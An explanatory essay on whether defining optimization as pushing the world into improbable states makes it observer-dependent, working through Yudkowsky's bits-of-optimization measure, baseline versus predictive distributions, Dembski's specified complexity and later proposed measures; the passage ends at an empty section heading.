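# Defining optimization as pushing the world into improbable states, and whether that makes it subjective

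## The definition and the objection to it

Optimization here means steering the world toward some outcomes and away from others. A chess player, whether a person or a program, optimizes by making moves that bring about a won game. Natural selection optimizes without a mind, by retaining the rare mutations that help an organism leave descendants. One definition of optimization is pushing the world into low-probability states. The objection is that a probability belongs to somebody's model of the world, so under this definition, whether something optimizes seems to depend on who is observing it.

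Mathematicians and engineers use "optimization" more narrowly, to mean finding the input that makes a given function largest or smallest. A student who works out that x(10 − x) is largest when x is 5 has solved an optimization problem in this sense, but need not have changed anything beyond the paper. Optimization in the sense of steering is about effects on the world. It doesn't require calculation, as natural selection shows, and its result need not be the best possible one. It also lacks an agreed formal definition. In *Defining optimization*, a group working in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, concedes that people mostly feel they "know it when they see it", and lists the search for a definition among its core research problems.

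### Outcomes, probabilities and bits

An outcome, or state, is one complete way the part of the world under discussion could turn out, such as one possible final position of a chess game. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better but does not measure how much better one is than another. Most chess players rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss.

"Probability" has more than one meaning, which causes much of the dispute. It can mean a degree of belief, or how strongly someone expects something given what they know. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, the forum where most of this debate takes place, defended that reading in *Probability is in the Mind* (2008). Suppose you learn that a coin is biased but not which way. You have no reason to favour either side, so you give heads a probability of one half, even though you know the coin favours one side. A robot with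 sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics watches the same flip and predicts the result with 90 percent accuracy. Yudkowsky argued that neither probability is the real one, because you and the robot have different partial information about the same coin.

An objective chance, by contrast, would be a feature of the physical world, whatever anybody knows. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) gives the example of the chance that a radioactive atom will decay in the next minute, and contrasts it with our estimate that one football team will beat another. The existence of such chances is controversial. Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025), in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, argue that even these chances belong to our description of things. The commenter Diamond objected from the other side that Yudkowsky's coin shows only that the probability is not a property of the coin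 alone, and that it could still be an objective property of the coin together with the mechanism that throws it. A definition of optimization that used only objective chances would avoid the objection that it depends on the observer, but nobody has a table of physical chances for chess games or car factories.

LessWrong calls an observer's model of the world the map and the world itself the territory. LessWrong's *Mind projection* gives the example of a coin that has landed under someone's hand. The coin already lies heads or tails in the territory, so the 50 percent probability is part of the observer's map.

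Improbability can be measured in bits, with each halving of the probability adding one bit. A fair coin has a one in eight chance of landing heads three times in a row, which is 3 bits of improbability.

### Yudkowsky's definition and what the slogan leaves out

Yudkowsky set out the definition in two posts of 2008, *Optimization* on 13 September and *Measuring Optimization Power* on 27 October. He expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence", and he wanted an answer that would not depend on whether a machine really thinks. His example was a Toyota Corolla. The car consists of about 10<sup>29</sup> atoms, and hardly any arrangements of that many atoms would make a vehicle. Even shuffling only the parts of its air conditioner would nearly always make the car worse. The Corolla is optimized because its designers had to find a tiny region in an enormous space of designs, though it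 is not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible.

Yudkowsky proposed measuring a process's optimization power by the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high in its preference ordering as the outcome it achieved. A smaller share means more powerful optimization, and a share of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits. The measure does not include the resources the process used. Yudkowsky reserved the word "intelligence" for *efficient* optimization, so he could call evolution stupid by human standards while admitting that human engineers cannot yet build a butterfly.

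The calculation needs the preference ordering and a baseline, which is a prior assignment of weights or probabilities to the outcomes. In the September post Yudkowsky described the baseline as a measure on the space of possibilities, which might be a simple count. In October he explained the resulting figure as the improbability of the event "in the absence of optimization", or the surprise you would feel if you supposed that no optimizer was around. The baseline distribution is then the set of probabilities that outcomes have on that supposition. The slogan about low-probability states leaves out both the ordering and the baseline, and without them it goes wrong in two ways.

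Without a preference ordering, the definition would count everything as an optimizer. Thirty coin flips push the world into a very improbable state, since every possible string of results has a probability of about one in a billion. The string calls for an explanation only if some mind wanted it. Someone could insist afterwards that the exact string was the target, and *Defining optimization* lists this move among the difficult cases that a good definition has to deal with. Yudkowsky's remedy was to test claims about preferences by their predictive value. We have grounds for speaking of an optimizer if stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the total description of what we observe.

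Without a baseline, the definition has nearly the opposite problem, because good optimizers tend to produce results that informed people expect. LessWrong's *Optimization*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the forum that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, gives the example of a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. You cannot predict his next move, but you can predict with some confidence that he will win. His victory is therefore a *high*-probability outcome for anyone who knows who is playing. It is improbable against some other standard, such as a player who picks legal moves at random. If "low-probability" meant improbable to a well-informed spectator, the definition would exclude the strong players it should cover.

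The shorthand was sometimes used on the forum. A December 2024 version of the LessWrong entry opened by describing optimization as a process that moves the world into "unexpected" states by "hitting small and low probability targets". It didn't mention the condition that no optimizer is present until the later section on measurement. The 2026 text has "otherwise-improbable states" near the top, and the word "otherwise" largely restores the comparison with what would happen without an optimizer.

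But the same 2026 entry begins by calling optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process", which sounds like something a critic would say. The idea dates to 2008, when Yudkowsky argued that we should describe a system by its goals only when no better description makes the talk of goals unnecessary. He called this an epistemic criterion more than a physical one. A sufficiently powerful mind, he wrote, might not need to describe a human being by their goals, because it could follow the regularities of our brains as we follow the moving parts of a machine. The original account therefore already included an observer, whose role was to decide whether calling something an optimizer is useful. How many bits of optimization to assign it is a separate question, and Yudkowsky's calculation for that uses only the ordering and the baseline. He did recognize that an observer's own intelligence can affect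 the baseline. A solution that comes to us easily seems probable, so we give little credit for it, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. In such cases, he wrote, we presume a base level of intelligence and measure improbability from there instead of from random noise. He regarded the resulting judgments of how impressive a solution is as more complicated than optimization power.

### Mini's post

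Ulisse Mini published *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* on LessWrong on 7 December 2022. (The tag stands for "alignment stream of thought" and marks unpolished notes.) The post begins with parables in which the more someone knows, the less room they have to suppose that things had gone differently. Asked to suppose that there had been no storm in Texas today, an ancient Greek imagines Zeus in a better temper. A weather expert, who saw the storm coming three days ago, also has to imagine different recent weather in the neighbouring states. A superintelligence can only reply that there had to be a storm.

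Mini then took up the slogan and tried it on three cases:

- Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path years in advance, so it is unclear how improbable its collision was.
- Many readers would call Elon Musk a powerful optimizer, yet a good enough predictor would have foreseen the success of Tesla and SpaceX.
- The world would look different without the Bible, but the credit for that difference might belong to the book or to its authors.

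These led him to ask whether optimization exists in the territory at all or is "an artifact of the map". He thought that the subjectiveness of probability "infects" every concept that uses it, and that the limitations of probability theory do too, including its difficulties with reasoners that have limited computing power. He added that if optimizing means pushing the universe into subjectively unlikely states, then all the confusion is now about what "pushing" means.

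Mini's argument is that optimization means making improbable things happen, and improbability is relative to what someone knows, so optimization is also relative to what someone knows. He did not claim to have proved this. He introduced the post as "random ranting" about things that confused him, and near the end he suspected that he had fallen for "a wrong question". He also saw little use for the argument in aligning AI, and he asked for other people's views. The post is best read as a puzzle, and a fair one, since the slogan as he quoted it does contain an unexplained probability.

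Mini was wrong to assume that a concept with a subjective ingredient must itself be subjective. A company's sales forecast, for example, is an opinion, and two analysts with different information will forecast differently, but we can check the accounts to see whether sales exceeded the published forecast. Whether the same is true of optimization depends on what "subjective" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

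### Three senses of "subjective"

"Subjective" sometimes means a matter of taste. If you prefer coffee to tea and I do not, neither of us is mistaken. The preference ordering does bring taste into the definition in a way, but the taste is the optimizer's. Yudkowsky said explicitly that powerful optimization processes need not share our values and that some minds would steer toward a future that is not good. An observer who hates the outcome can still work out how high it ranks in the optimizer's own ordering, and should get the same figure as one who loves it.

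A judgment can also be subjective because it depends on the observer's information, which has little to do with taste. Another puzzle from *Probability is in the Mind* illustrates this. I hold two cards from a pack that contains only the aces and twos of hearts and spades. If you ask whether I have at least one ace and I say yes, the probability that I have both is 1/5, because five of the six possible pairs remain and one of them is the pair of aces. If you ask instead whether I have the ace of spades and I say yes, three pairs remain and the probability is 1/3. The probabilities differ, even if I hold the same cards in both cases, because you have learned different things. Someone who gives 1/2 as the probability in either case has still made a mistake in the calculation.

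Other quantities are relative to a stated reference. A mountain has one height above sea level and another above the valley floor, but once we say which we mean, the answer doesn't depend on who is asking or what they know. Optimization power can work the same way. Suppose a safe has a million combinations, only one of which opens it, and the owner dials the right one. Relative to dialling at random, the open door represents about 20 bits. That figure is the same for the owner, who was almost certain the door would open, and for a stranger who would have bet against it, because the calculation doesn't use their expectations.

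The force of Mini's objection depends on the sense in which optimization is subjective. Nobody in this debate seriously holds that it is a matter of taste. If it depends on the observer's information, then every claim that something optimizes must specify an observer, and an observer who could foresee everything would find no optimization anywhere. If it is relative to a stated baseline, such claims are as objective as claims about altitude. Someone still has to choose the baseline, though, and it is not obvious that optimization has a natural one, as altitude has sea level.

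## How improbability is turned into a measure

A measure based on improbability alone would give every sequence of 30 coin flips the same 30 bits, whether it was a run of heads or an ordinary jumble. Yudkowsky's formula instead uses the probability of doing at least as well as the actual result. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Rank the outcomes from worst to best, with ties where necessary.
2. Collect all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. These form the target region, T.
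3. Add up their probabilities under the baseline distribution p. The total is p(T).
4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm, −log<sub>2</sub> p(T). This is the optimization power in bits.

Suppose someone wants heads, and ranks the sequences by how many heads they contain.

| Heads in 30 flips | Probability of that exact sequence | Probability of at least as many heads | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
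| 15 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 0.57 | 0.8 bits |
| 20 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 0.049 | 4.3 bits |
| 25 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 0.00016 | 12.6 bits |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 1 in 1.07 billion | 30 bits |

A sequence with 15 heads earns less than one bit, because more than half of all sequences do at least as well.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and co-authors, 2023), a review of attempts to improve on Yudkowsky's formula, gives a smaller example. If there are eight equally likely outcomes and you achieve the second best, two of the eight are at least as good as yours, so p(T) is 1/4 and you have exerted 2 bits of optimization. The best outcome would count as 3 bits and the worst as 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

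Someone who picked among the eight outcomes at random, though, would score about 1.1 bits on average rather than zero, so a small positive score means little. Taking the difference between two states' scores avoids some of this problem. Moving from the fourth-best outcome, worth 1 bit, to the best adds 2 bits, and staying at the same outcome adds nothing.

### Dividing up the outcomes

The forum's wiki explained a one-in-a-million solution as one that would take a million random tries to equal. *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 forum post, asks what a random try is. Counting the outcomes answers that question only after someone has decided what counts as one outcome.

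In the second-best-of-eight case, your score depends on how the outcomes are divided, even though your achievement stays the same. If you divide the worst outcome into nine kinds of failure, only two of the resulting 16 outcomes are at least as good as yours, so your score rises to 3 bits. If you instead divide the best outcome into nine kinds of success, ten of the 16 are at least as good as yours, and your score falls to 0.7 bits.

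A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an extreme example of this, a list containing "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and "a zillion ways to break the laws of physics". Anything that prefers the laws to hold would look extremely good at optimization. If the list included a million violations, a stone lying in a field would score about 20 bits.

The commenter concluded that the measure needs a "counterfactual prior", which could be the probabilities of what would happen with no optimizer or with something else in its place. This solves the problem because any sensible prior gives violations of physics a negligible probability, however many of them someone lists. Dividing an outcome also becomes harmless, because the nine kinds of failure together have the same probability as the single failure did. Counting went wrong because it treats every item on a list as equally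 probable, which is itself an unstated baseline distribution.

When outcomes vary continuously, there are no separate items to count, and there is more than one way to spread probability evenly. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with sides of up to 10 cm for a customer who wants them as large as possible, and it cuts one with 9 cm sides. If you spread probability evenly over lengths, 10 percent of it lies at 9 cm or above, and the tile scores 3.3 bits. If you spread it evenly over areas, 19 percent lies at 81 cm² or above, and the same tile scores 2.4 bits. Once people agree on a distribution, the score is the same whether they describe the tile by its side or its area, but geometry doesn't determine which distribution they should use.

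The size of the space raises a similar problem. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* considered the search for a short program that reproduces the human genome. The search is probably just as hard whether it covers all programs of up to one gigabyte or all those of up to ten. But if you simply count programs and prefer shorter ones, the same solution scores about 72 billion bits higher in the larger space.

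The formula is a poor measure of difficulty, but Yudkowsky did not intend it as one. A commenter called Toby illustrated the problem with two tasks. One is to output 10 million bits so that no two neighbours are the same, which only two strings satisfy. The other is to output 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song. The song is plainly harder for us, yet it scores fewer bits of optimization because vastly more strings qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because we see at once that a short program would solve it. If we could only submit random strings to a black box and learn whether they passed, the first task would be harder.

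### Choosing the ordering after the fact

The formula accepts any ordering, even one chosen afterward to rank the actual result highest, so any sequence of 30 coin flips can be made to score 30 bits. Alex Altair, who has been developing Yudkowsky's measure into a fuller theory, discusses this in *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) as a "paradox" in his own framework. He notes that the problem is worse in the continuous case, where any single point has a probability of zero, so a process that reached it would get an infinite score.

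A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* suggested discovering an agent's goal by trying every possible ordering to see which fits best, but immediately saw that this would not help. Every agent's goal would turn out to be that the laws of physics should hold, and every agent would be achieving it perfectly.

Yudkowsky answered with his test of whether talk of goals shortens the description. Sending a friend the result of the 30 flips takes 30 bits. You could say instead that a mind wanted a certain sequence and got it, but you would still need 30 bits to spell out the sequence, so mentioning a mind doesn't shorten the message. But "She wants to win at chess" is a short message that helps to predict the results of hundreds of games.

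According to Yudkowsky, we use some of our evidence to suppose that an optimizer exists, some to infer its goal, and some to estimate its power. The supposition is justified only if it then predicts the remaining evidence well enough to make up for the evidence used. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "the coin always comes up heads" explains the results without assigning the coin a goal. Yudkowsky conceded to Toby that with only a single problem to go on, stating the goal may not make the message any shorter than stating the output would.

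Altair reaches a similar answer through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Twenty heads in a row make us suspect the coin, even though a fair coin is just as unlikely to produce any other sequence of 20, because we have a rival hypothesis that the coin always lands heads. If we gave that hypothesis a probability of only 1 in 10,000 beforehand, it would be about 100 times as likely as a fair coin after the flips, since a coin that always lands heads is certain to produce this result and a fair coin has about a one in a million chance.

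We could also explain a patternless sequence by supposing that the coin was rigged to produce exactly that sequence. But 20 flips can produce about a million sequences, so we have to divide the probability we give to rigged coins of this sort among about a million of them. Each coin's share is about a million times smaller than the total, which cancels the advantage it gains from predicting the result perfectly.

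Altair applies the same reasoning to optimizers, comparing the hypothesis that a system reached its final state by chance with the hypothesis that some mechanism optimized toward that state. He would give higher priors to hypotheses that a short program can express, an idea based on Kolmogorov complexity. He also gives a reason to expect real optimizers to have simple targets. If an optimizer stores its ordering inside itself, the ordering must be much smaller than a full description of the system, because the optimizer is only a part of the system.

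Both answers are good reasons to ignore an ordering copied from the result. Neither changes the formula, which still gives the copied sequence 30 bits under that ordering. They are about which orderings to take seriously, and that depends on our other hypotheses and how probable we thought each was to begin with.

### An older dispute about improbable targets

The mathematician William Dembski had met the same difficulty in defending intelligent design, the view that some features of nature are the work of an intelligent cause. His book *The Design Inference* (1998) held that we may reject chance as the explanation of an event if the event is improbable and also "specified", which means roughly that it fits a pattern we did not simply tailor to it. Dembski (2005), in *Specification*, gave a later version of the idea as a formula:

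σ = −log<sub>2</sub>[φ<sub>S</sub>(T) × P(T|H)]

Here P(T|H) is the probability of hitting the target T if the chance hypothesis H is true. The factor φ<sub>S</sub>(T) is the number of patterns that S, the person describing the event, could state at least as simply as T. Without this factor, the formula would have the same form as Yudkowsky's. Dembski explained the factor with an archer who hits a tiny target on a large wall, which is not impressive if the wall is covered with tiny targets.

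In poker, for example, only four of the 2.6 million possible hands are royal flushes, so a royal flush has 19.3 bits of improbability. "Four aces and the king of diamonds" describes a single hand, which has 21.3 bits. But we could describe a great many hands in that much detail and only a few as briefly as "royal flush", so the royal flush has the higher σ. Dembski's specified complexity also multiplies by the number of observers and the number of opportunities for the event to happen.

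The subscript S makes the result depend on a particular describer. Dembski's example is a string of 100 binary digits that passes simple tests of randomness but is a list of the binary numbers in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Someone who notices this can describe the string very briefly, while someone who doesn't has to copy it out. They would disagree about σ even if they agreed about the chance hypothesis.

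In *How Not to Detect Design*, their review of Dembski's book, the philosophers Fitelson, Stephens and Sober (1999) objected that his conditions for a specification were either too easy to meet or dependent on a choice of language. Dembski required that we be able to describe the event using our background knowledge. But we could do that by writing out descriptions of every possible result, or by writing down a tautology, which fits any event.

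They also argued that improbability cannot count against chance without a rival hypothesis. If Jones holds one of 10,000 lottery tickets and wins, we need not conclude that somebody rigged the lottery. Suppose you know that an urn contains either 10 percent or 1 percent green balls, and seven of the ten balls you draw are green. That is very improbable on both hypotheses, but one of them must be true, and the evidence clearly favours the 10 percent urn.

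Fitelson and colleagues took their main example from Dembski's book. Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey, decided which party came first on the ballot, and said he used a fair draw. The Democrats came first 40 times out of 41. If we rank the possible records by how often the Democrats came first, this one scores about 36 bits. But for Fitelson and colleagues, the relevant point was that the record is far more probable if Caputo favoured his party than if he drew fairly.

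Dembski replied in *Another Way to Detect Design?* that their method has a selection problem of its own. According to him, we should not compare the probabilities of Caputo's exact record. We should compare the probabilities of the whole group of records that would look equally suspicious, and their method gives no account of how to choose that group. (He also pointed out that the court had not found Caputo guilty of cheating and had only suggested safeguards for future draws.)

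The critics have the better argument about whether Caputo cheated. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that he had a 95 percent chance of putting the Democrats first each time. His exact record is about 14 billion times more probable under that hypothesis than under a fair draw, and we can calculate this without grouping any records together. Dembski has a stronger point when he complains that many hypotheses about designers do not supply a figure like 95 percent. We do need to group records to measure *how much* optimization there was, because every exact record of 41 draws has the same probability under a fair draw and would score 41 bits.

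A large number of bits does not by itself show that an optimizer was at work. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* made this point against Yudkowsky's remark that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimizers. If we knew that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The bits would also not be evidence for a designer over evolution, since Yudkowsky's measure applies to natural selection in the same way as to an engineer.

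### Scoring actions and using utilities

MacDermott and co-authors extend the formula from single outcomes to actions with uncertain results by taking the average. An action with an even chance of producing the best or the second-best of the eight outcomes scores 2.5 bits, the average of 3 and 2.

They also wanted the measure to reflect *how much* better one outcome is than another, which an ordering leaves out. They thought achieving the second best of three outcomes should score higher when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. This requires a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that an agent choosing between gambles prefers the one with the higher average. The numbers have no natural zero or unit, much like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a measure of optimization should give the same answer if someone doubles every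 utility or adds 100 to each.

Their own attempt measures every utility from the worst outcome and replaces p(T) with the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Changing the zero or the unit of utility doesn't affect this share, but the measure gives less credit for achieving the second-best outcome when it is almost as good as the best, which is the reverse of the original intuition. Suppose four equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 9 and 10. Achieving the 9 earns 0.07 bits, because the 9 and the 10 together make up 19/20 of the total. If the second-best outcome were worth only 2, achieving it would earn 0.12 bits.

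MacDermott and co-authors rejected this measure for another reason, its sensitivity to the worst outcome. They wrote that adding an outcome with a terrible utility and no chance of happening could make the score arbitrarily low. Adding such an outcome does change the score, but it raises it. In the example above, achieving the 10 scores 1 bit. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000, achieving the 10 scores 1.99 bits, and as that negative utility falls further, the score approaches the 2 bits given by Yudkowsky's formula. The objection still holds, because an outcome that cannot happen should not affect the score.

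John Wentworth's approach uses no default distribution. He showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to making the result as short as possible to describe, in a code that gives better outcomes shorter descriptions. The length of a description is measured in bits, but MacDermott and co-authors found that one action's advantage over another in bits equals its advantage in expected utility. Doubling every utility therefore doubles that advantage, even though the agent's preferences have not changed.

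In August 2023 they wrote down what they wanted from a measure that takes a default distribution, the distribution an action produces and a utility function. They had six formal conditions:

- Small changes in the inputs should produce only small changes in the score.
- The unit of utility should not matter.
- The zero of utility should not matter.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was by default should score zero.
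- Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility should score higher.
- Choosing between two actions at random should earn the correspondingly weighted average of their scores.

Yudkowsky's formula violates some of these. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that is certain to produce the outcome with utility 3 scores 0.58 bits. An action that is equally likely to produce the outcome with utility 0 or the one with utility 4 scores 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is 2 rather than 3.

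The paper then proves that any measure which meets all six conditions is expected utility in another form. The averaging condition requires an action's score to be the average of the scores for the individual outcomes. The fifth condition requires these outcome scores to rank all gambles as the utility function does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that two functions which rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero and their unit. The outcome scores are therefore the original utilities on a new scale, with zero at the default's expected utility.

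This is an impossibility result only if we add their informal seventh condition, that the measure should be interesting and not merely repeat expected utility. They left open whether a clever choice of unit could satisfy it.

We might also doubt the conditions. One reader imagined someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a stranger at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, the fifth condition gives it the higher score, but it isn't obvious that taking the job requires more optimization. Altair's more basic objection is that only an agent that has to choose between gambles needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, and he regards optimization as simpler than agency. In natural selection, mutations arise and some die out, without any comparison between a 70 percent chance of one result and a 60 percent chance of another. If he is right, using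 only an ordering of outcomes is not a defect in Yudkowsky's formula.

### Garrabrant's least-disturbance proposal

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging condition and crediting an action with the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would have produced an expected utility at least as high. Any disturbance beyond this counts as wasted motion. A separate term lowers the score of actions that make things worse.

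The published version measures disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The order of the two distributions matters, and the paper uses D(p‖p′), where p is the default distribution and p′ is the disturbed one. This quantity is infinite whenever p′ gives zero probability to an outcome that was possible under p. An action that is certain to bring about the best outcome gives every other outcome zero probability, so it gets an infinite score even if success was already quite likely by default.

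Suppose success has a default probability of one half. Actions that raise it to 90, 99 and 99.9 percent score 0.74, 2.33 and 3.98 bits, and the score rises without limit as success approaches certainty. If we reverse the order and use D(p′‖p), the same actions score 0.53, 0.92 and 0.99 bits, and certain success scores 1 bit. Certain success at something with a default probability of one in a million would score about 20 bits. Yudkowsky's formula gives the same values for these two cases of certain success, so the proposal presumably needs the reversed order for gains. The published version is consistent, since it allows infinite scores, but it gives a guaranteed coin-toss win and a guaranteed lottery win the same infinite score.

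Measures that correct the divergence still depend on the default distribution, p. Garrabrant's measure is a distance from p, the rescaled utilities in the 2023 theorem are zero at the expected utility under p, and the attempt that starts from the worst outcome uses p to weight every term. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) tries to combine a process's performance at different moments using an ordering without probabilities, and finds that this allows little more than picking out one moment, such as the worst. One remedy it considers is Altair's version of the bits, which reintroduces a probability distribution.

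The commenter who listed the zillion ways to break physics thought this was unavoidable, writing that a measure said to do without a counterfactual prior will turn out to be equivalent to some choice of prior "while pretending it is 'objective'". Wentworth's measure is a partial exception because it doesn't use a default, but it depends instead on an arbitrary unit of utility. None of the measures that compare a result with a default can be calculated until someone supplies p.

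## Whose probabilities count: asteroids and predictable successes

Defining optimization as pushing the world into low-probability states doesn't specify whose probability distribution p to use. A natural guess is your own predictive distribution, which draws on everything you know, including what you know about any optimizers at work. An outcome then counts as improbable if you did not expect it. The asteroid in Mini's post is a good test of this reading.

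Suppose an asteroid hits the Earth. Asteroids have no preferences, so we have to lend this one an ordering, and we can rank hitting above missing. The target region is then the impact alone, and the score depends only on how probable the observer thought the impact was. Here are some invented figures:

| What the observer knows | Probability of impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only that one such asteroid in a million hits | 0.0001% | 19.9 bits |
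| A rough orbit | 1% | 6.6 bits |
| A better orbit | 50% | 1 bit |
| A precise orbit | 99% | 0.0145 bits |

Every row describes the same asteroid on the same path. If an astronomer miscalculated and gave the impact a one in a billion chance, the impact would score 29.9 bits, so on this reading the error would make the asteroid a stronger optimizer.

Good forecasters who measured optimization by their own probabilities would hardly ever find an optimizer. To score 10 bits, a process has to land in a top-ranked region to which the forecaster gave at most one chance in 1,024. If the forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that things called 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time, this can happen at most about once in 1,024 tries. For the same reason, no process, however capable, can average more than about 1.44 bits. Picking at random among eight equally likely outcomes already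 averages 1.1 bits, so even a chess champion could average only slightly more than random choice.

### Successes that somebody foresaw

Tesla and SpaceX raise the same difficulty. Suppose a casual investor gave their joint success one chance in a thousand, and a much better predictor gave it 95 percent. The investor would credit Elon Musk with about 10 bits of optimization, and the predictor would credit him with 0.07 bits.

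The astronomer, though, was confident because of the asteroid's orbit, while this predictor was presumably confident partly because of Musk's own plans, abilities and money. It seems perverse to give someone less credit for a success because we correctly judged that he could bring it about.

Yudkowsky raised a purer case in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Researchers had recently developed a program that plays provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. Anyone who has followed the proof is certain that the program will not lose, so they assign that outcome a predictive probability of 1, and it scores zero bits.

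A reader wanted the measure to reflect how hard a search is, and Yudkowsky answered that a problem one mind solves with little effort can stump another. If solutions found with little effort did not count, he wrote, we would have to say that playing checkers requires no optimization power, because a program can solve it as deterministically as water runs downhill. He meant this as a reductio, but a commenter called Tim took it literally and objected that it would be very odd to call something an optimization problem only as long as we lack the solution. Yudkowsky then clarified that he considered the program "the maximally powerful (if not maximally efficient) optimizer" for that game, and that its being deterministic or provably correct was irrelevant.

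Using the predictive distribution leads to the opposite conclusion, even for imperfect players. By this measure, the more reliable we know an optimizer to be, the less it optimizes. If a chess program wins half its games against you, each win scores 1 bit. If its programmers improve it until it wins 999 games in 1,000, and you know this, each win scores 0.0014 bits.

Garrett Baker raised this paradox in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. It seemed wrong to him that learning how an agent works should make its results objectively less optimized, or that an algorithm should stop being an optimization algorithm because its programmer knows where it will end up. He wrote, "But then if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer!" He compared the measure to defining "atom" by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Such a definition might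 help detect atoms, but Baker doubted anyone could build an atomic theory on it.

### Supposing that no optimizer is around

Yudkowsky's formula instead uses the baseline distribution, which assumes that no optimizer is at work, though we don't have to believe this assumption to use it. One reply to Baker conceded that the result no longer surprises us once we take the optimizer into account, but explained that it is no less optimized.

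Yudkowsky's example of a drive to the airport shows how far apart the two distributions can be. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines visiting a distant city where a friend drives him to the airport. He doesn't know the streets, so he can't predict which way his friend will go at each junction, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. He can do this without knowing where in the city they started, as long as he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight and is a good enough planner to get him there.

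Suppose the drive has ten junctions with three choices at each, and ten of the 59,049 possible routes reach the airport in time. Yudkowsky's predictive probability of catching the flight might be 95 percent, which would score 0.07 bits. A driver who chose at random at every junction would have a probability of about one in 5,900, which scores 12.5 bits.

Abram Demski, another writer on the forum, has pointed out that the random driver isn't simply what Yudkowsky expects. If we sampled possible drives from Yudkowsky's actual beliefs, the turns would look random but the car would still arrive on time, whichever route it took, because Yudkowsky believes that his friend is heading for the airport. To get the baseline he has to set aside that belief and keep the rest of what he knows. (Exactly how to set a belief like this aside is a difficult question in its own right.)

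The two distributions also respond differently to news. Let O be the statement that a competent friend is driving, and let T be arriving in time. Then the predictive probability is

P(T) = P(T | O) × P(O) + P(T | not O) × P(not O)

If Yudkowsky at first thinks there is an even chance that his friend knows the city, P(T) is about 0.475 and an arrival would score 1.07 bits. When he learns that his friend has lived there for 20 years, P(O) rises to nearly 1 and P(T) to 0.95, so the score falls to 0.07 bits. If the baseline is instead P(T | not O), learning that O is true doesn't change it, and the score stays at 12.5 bits.

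This resolves the paradox about reliable optimizers. The checkers program keeps a high score because we compare it with something like a player who makes random legal moves, and the proof has no bearing on how well such a player would do. The predictor who foresaw the success of Tesla and SpaceX can give Musk as much credit as the investor does, if they agree on how the companies would have done without an optimizer. One commenter on Mini's post pointed out that a powerful enough predictor can anticipate the effect of the optimization, but the optimizer still has to carry it out.

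It also answers an objection to the airport example. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the same post, observed that he could not predict any single toss of a fair coin but could be quite confident that about half of many tosses would be heads. Here too the result is predictable and the steps are not, yet the coin is presumably not an optimizer. Suppose that someone wants between 450 and 550 heads in 1,000 tosses. The probability of this is about 99.9 percent. The baseline, which assumes that there is no optimizer, gives the same probability because we never thought there was one, so the coin scores only 0.002 bits. The friend's score is high because his arrival is probable given what we know about him *and* improbable given random turns.

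Altair describes two situations in which people might use the measure, and they help explain why the slogan sounds right. In the first, you climb a hill expecting a natural forest, find a grid of suburban houses, and realize at once that this can't be chance. You hadn't considered an optimizer before then, so your predictive distribution was practically the same as your baseline, and your surprise was a good measure of the optimization. In the second, you admire the competence of a friend you have known for years. Nothing he does surprises you any more, so you have to imagine what a typical person would do in his place. The slogan works only in the first situation, because in the second your predictive distribution differs from your baseline.

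### Events that have already happened

A commenter on Mini's post explained that "low probability" refers to some prior distribution, and added that the collision has probability 1 once it has happened. Another replied that this was the source of the confusion, because an event that is going to happen already has probability 1. If that were right, every event that happens would score zero, because −log<sub>2</sub> 1 is 0.

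Once you learn that an event has happened, its probability for you is 1. That is so for every event, including a lottery win and a run of 30 heads, so we can't learn anything about optimization in particular from it. Learning the outcome also doesn't change how probable the event was under the distribution you had before, just as a horse's win doesn't change the fact that its odds before the race were 100 to 1.

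In a comment on another subject, Altair distinguishes Bayes' theorem from Bayesian inference, which people often confuse. Bayes' theorem relates probabilities within a single distribution and doesn't involve time. Bayesian inference is the practice of replacing your distribution with a new one when you observe something. After seeing the asteroid land, you should replace the distribution you use for predictions. But you calculate optimization power from the baseline distribution, so the answer is the same after the event as before.

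The claim that a future event already has probability 1 fails for a different reason. It may be true today that the asteroid will hit next year without anybody having grounds to be certain of it. On the reading of probability that Yudkowsky defended with his biased coin, someone who doesn't know the asteroid's orbit should still give the impact a low probability. Objective chances would all be 1 or 0 in a deterministic world, so using them instead would mean giving up talk of improbability altogether, even for coin tosses.

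### What still depends on the observer

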